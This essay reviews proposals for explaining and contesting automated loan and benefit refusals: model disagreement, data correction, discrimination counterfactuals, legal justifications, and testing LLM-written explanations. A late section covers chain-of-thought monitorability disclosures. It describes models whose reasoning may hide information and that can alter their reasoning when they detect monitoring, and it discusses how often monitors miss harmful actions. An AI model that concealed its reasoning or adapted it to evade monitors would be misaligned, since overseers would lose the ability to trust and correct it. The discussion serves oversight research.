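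Freiesleben and colleagues prove that LIME and a method called Anchors have the same limit. An Anchor is a set of conditions, such as high debts and a new job, under which the model gives nearly all similar applicants the same answer. If a loan officer knows that some of those applicants deserve the opposite answer, the model is wrong about someone, but perhaps not about her. LIME shows even less, since a coefficient that points the wrong way proves only that some nearby score is off, and every nearby decision may still be right. (The German model was an easy target. It was an overgrown decision tree that was right 68% of the time, when approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.)

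They propose giving her three other kinds of evidence. One is how far equally good models disagree about her. The lender trains many models by the same procedure, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and reports how many would have approved her. If 60 out of 100 refuse her and 40 approve her, then 40 are wrong if she should be refused and 60 are wrong if she shouldn't. In general:

chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares

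Freiesleben and colleagues count this as evidence that can justify a reversal, which seems too strong. The bound can never exceed 50%, and in this example most of the models support the refusal. The bound describes the role of chance in which model the lender came to use. Even full agreement wouldn't prove the refusal right, since models trained on the same records can make the same mistake. Disagreement is a better reason for a person to review the case than to reverse the decision.

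Wrong input data is a much stronger ground for challenging a refusal. If a rejected applicant's file still lists a loan she has paid off, the lender can correct it and run the model again. If the result changes, the lender can't easily defend the refusal, because it would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. To make this challenge, the applicant needs to see her data and be able to test the model on a limited number of altered applications.

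She could also offer evidence that the model didn't use. Perhaps it counts the months in her current job but has no record of the six years she spent doing the same work elsewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a proof that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but the proof works only for a cut-off of 50%. Suppose a lender approves people with more than a 90% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each appear to have a 95% chance. It would approve them all, and five would default. Now suppose further evidence shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have a 90% chance. The lender would refuse the second 50, 45 of whom would have repaid, so it would make 45 mistakes instead of five. By the lender's own standards this is no worse, since a 90% cut-off makes sense if one default costs as much as nine lost borrowers, but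 it is worse for the borrowers. The proof also assumes that the lender sees the new evidence for everyone, whereas applicants will submit only what favours them.

All this would be expensive, because the lender would have to train extra models that meet its fairness standards, answer queries that may reveal how its model works, and read whatever applicants send. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that a lender that can't provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

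### What counterfactuals can add

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Under this distinction, an odd counterfactual or disagreement among models can get a refused application reviewed, even if neither shows that the refusal was wrong.

They think counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for finding data errors. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A letter that gave the ratio she needed would reveal the mistake, because she could work out that hers was already lower. A letter about the size of her deposit would be equally true but wouldn't reveal the mistake. The bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

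Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is strong grounds for complaint, whether or not the applicant would have been good at the job. This is compatible with Freiesleben and colleagues' findings, because they deliberately left ethical objections aside. But a program that searches for recourse won't produce this sentence, since it looks for things people can change, and a company has no incentive to volunteer it.

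Checking for every form of discrimination takes many counterfactuals, because a model might favour white men without favouring white women or other men. Three protected characteristics can change in seven combinations, and ten can change in 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that applicants choose their own queries, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. They would limit the number of queries, because an outsider with enough queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information. They admit that their proposal could be costly, might help people game the model, and wouldn't guarantee that an applicant asks the right question. They leave open how much cost is reasonable.

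### A justification in place of an explanation

Most applicants can't run such an investigation, and Górski (2026) thinks technical explanations serve them badly anyway, as he writes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. Developers designed these methods for themselves, and the output can mislead other people. For example, a model may give income half the weight across all applicants, even though credit history decided a particular applicant's case. Górski argues that the lender owes the applicant a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and how they lead to the refusal. A Polish court may rely on an expert witness, but it can't simply say in its judgment that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise give its own reasons.

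This would let a lender keep an accurate opaque model and still send a letter that people can understand. The main drawback is the time it takes to write good reasons. Górski suggests that a language model could draft them, with a layer of expert rules to limit its mistakes, but is still developing such a system.

One objection is that a good justification can hide a bad reason. Górski accepts that a judge's published reasons may be quite different from the real motives, which may include bias, but doesn't explain how anyone would discover the bias. A letter that cites the woman's high debts could meet Górski's standard even if the model refused her because of her religion. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 cited the debt-to-income ratio for both of the applications that differed only in religion.

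Górski also cites European guidance that a lender should state which categories of data it used, why they are relevant and how it used them in the decision. This statement would expose a model that takes religion as an input, but not one that infers religion from a postcode. Much of the statement could also be the same for every applicant, in which case it wouldn't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

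Górski objects that technical explanations may not match what the model did, but a legal justification doesn't have to match it either. The proposal is easier to defend as described in the paper's abstract, which includes both. Someone could then change an applicant's religion, run the model again and see whether the stated reason still holds. European lenders may need to provide both anyway, since the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure actually applied.

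### Testing whether the advice works

A reason can be true and sound and still be useless as advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing. Its assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a suitable home. Either fact makes it ineligible. Google's Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by citing only the assets. If the family spent down its assets and applied again, the housing agency would still refuse it because of the home.

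The study tested how often this happens when a language model explains a decision that a set of written rules has made:

1. It turned seven rule systems into programs. Four control access to computer systems, and the others cover US food assistance, student aid and public housing.
2. It drew 420 refusals, half with a single reason and half with several.
3. It gave 20 language models the rules, the request and the decision, and collected 141,750 explanations. (The larger models explained only refusals with several reasons.)
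4. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited.
5. A program checked whether any change to those facts, with the request itself unchanged, would reverse the decision.

An explanation passes if it cites at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the refusal. When a refusal had several reasons, an explanation that gave only one correct reason almost never passed in six of the seven systems. The strongest commercial models passed on 92% to 99% of these refusals, and the smallest open models on 23% to 70%. When there were four or more reasons, the commercial models averaged only 84%.

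Checking whether the reasons were true didn't catch these failures. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would have left the person refused even if they had acted on the explanation. When GPT-6 Luna rated explanations for correctness, it rated a passing explanation above a failing one only 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. When it rated whether acting on the explanation would work, the figure was 97%. Weaker judges did less well on that question.

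The simplest remedy was to ask for every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that most needed to improve. The small models' explanations then cited an average of 4.6 facts, up from 3.3, and more of those facts were irrelevant. Longer lists also reveal more of the rules, which matters much more for a computer system under attack than for food assistance.

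The pass rates are optimistic because an explanation passes if some change to the cited facts would work, even if it doesn't mention that change. When the researcher asked three small models what the person should change and then made those changes, the request succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time. The results also depend on a language model's reading of the explanations, although a human check of 200 explanations reached the same verdict on 95% of them. The study didn't test lending, where many models add up evidence instead of applying separate thresholds.

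The same failure can occur with a scorecard, though. The woman who lost 30 points for her debts and 20 for her new job can pass by fixing either. If she had also lost 25 points for a missed payment, she would have 25 points left. Fixing her debts alone would bring her to 55, still below the pass mark of 60, so a letter that mentioned only her debts would be true but would leave out changes she needs to make to pass. A lender can catch this before sending the letter by running its model on the application with the suggested changes.

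This proposal needs the fewest resources of the five, but it tests only recourse. The letter might pass even if its advice had little to do with why the lender refused her, or if the refusal itself was wrong. Sometimes she also can't do anything to change the outcome. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons rested on facts that people can't reasonably change, such as citizenship. A good letter should then say so, but the study didn't measure whether language models do.

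### Different explanations for different readers

The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, published a paper on AI explainability in 2025. It proposes fitting each explanation to the person who receives it and also relying on other controls. It accepts that a bank might use a model that is harder to explain if the model performs better and the bank manages the risks properly.

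Górski likewise doubts that one explanation can suit developers, auditors and customers. For the car loan, the other controls might include limits on where the lender uses the model, regular checks of its predictions against actual repayments, and a person who can stop the model. Huang and Grote describe a similar division of labour, in which experts validate, audit and monitor a model, and the public is entitled to know that they have done so.

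This approach resolves the conflict between accuracy and explanation by requiring less of the explanation, and it fits how supervisors already work. The bank needs staff who can run the controls, and the supervisor needs staff who can challenge them. But such controls protect applicants only on average. If a model is right about 95% of people, good monitoring can confirm that figure without showing whether a particular applicant is among the other 5%. Huang and Grote object that replacing individual explanations with expert testing would take away applicants' ability to defend themselves. Separate explanations may also contradict each other, so someone should check that the applicant's letter agrees with what the loan officer saw.

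### Disclosing how far written reasoning can be relied on

If the lender's model is a language model, the supervisor also needs to know how much its written reasoning is worth. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want the developers of the most advanced models to report five things:

- **Access:** whether qualified outsiders can read the full reasoning and check relevant details of the model's design.
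- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4.
- **Faithfulness:** how the model does on several tests of whether its reasoning matches its calculation.
- **Detection:** what share of harmful actions a monitoring system misses.
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as see the model's actions.

Developers need several tests of faithfulness because a model's reasoning can be misleading in different ways. Besides using the hint test and inserting mistakes, they could reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording may have carried hidden information.

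Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now publish. None of the three reports all five measures, but at least one has reported each. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Davies and Bearman also want developers to track how well a model can change its reasoning when it detects that it is being monitored. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better at this than its predecessors, but this ability doesn't show that the model actually hides its reasoning.

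This wouldn't resolve the conflict between capability and readability, but it would show how much readability developers are giving up. Reporting scores should be fairly easy. Sharing the full reasoning is riskier, because competitors could train models on it and it may contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to groups such as accredited researchers and governments. Developers have already shared full reasoning with the evaluator METR under agreed terms.

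Disclosure may not change what developers do. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway, and Davies and Bearman concede that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to change its behavior. Their proposal lets developers choose their own tests, so that methods can improve and are harder to game. But this makes results difficult to compare, and a developer could pick the test that makes its model look best.

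The scores come from general tests, many of which concern sabotage and other harmful acts, so a model could do well on them and still leave religion out of a loan memo. The disclosures could warn a lender against relying on a model's reasoning, but they can't show that a particular memo is true. The lender would have to test that on loan applications.

### One refused loan under all five proposals

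Suppose the lender scores applications with a random forest and uses a language model to write its letters. The woman's file puts her debt payments at 45% of her income, but this includes a loan she has paid off, and the true figure is 38%. She has been in her job for four months. The forest refuses her, and would approve her only if her debts were below 40% and she had been in her job for a year. Her case might go like this:

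1. The language model drafts a letter that mentions only her debts. The lender runs the forest with lower debts, finds that it still refuses her, and has the letter rewritten to name her job too.
2. She receives the letter with a copy of her data and notices the old loan. The lender corrects the file, but the forest still refuses her because of her job.
3. A case worker helps her choose a few queries. Changing her sex doesn't change the answer, but adding eight months in her job does. She now knows what is left to dispute, although the forest could still be using other inputs as proxies for her sex.
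4. The lender runs 100 equally good models on the corrected application, and 45 approve it. That isn't enough to reverse the refusal, but it is enough to send the case to a loan officer.
5. She shows the officer that she did the same work for six years at another firm. The officer either approves the loan or writes a justification for refusing it.
6. The supervisor sees how many letters failed the lender's test and how many appeals succeeded, across all applicants.

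The disclosures about chain of thought hardly matter here, because the language model only writes the letter and the lender can check its claims against the forest. If the language model made the decision, the disclosures would matter much more, and the lender would have to repeat each query several times.

Several of the proposals work better together. Testing the letter makes the advice useful, and showing her the data may show her that she doesn't need it. The officer's justification is also more trustworthy here than in Górski's version, because the officer decides on evidence anyone can read, and the stated reasons can be the real ones.

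Some of these proposals conflict with each other. Advising a refused applicant to pay off debts and wait eight months encourages her to accept the refusal, so the lender should first ask her to check her data. An officer who has to defend a refusal may look for the best argument instead of the real reason, so the lender should run the discrimination queries before anyone writes the justification. Applicants also learn more about how to game the model from each query and each extra reason, and the supervisor needs detail while the applicant needs a short letter. A lender with a scorecard would avoid much of this work, because the applicant could work out for herself what each change would do.
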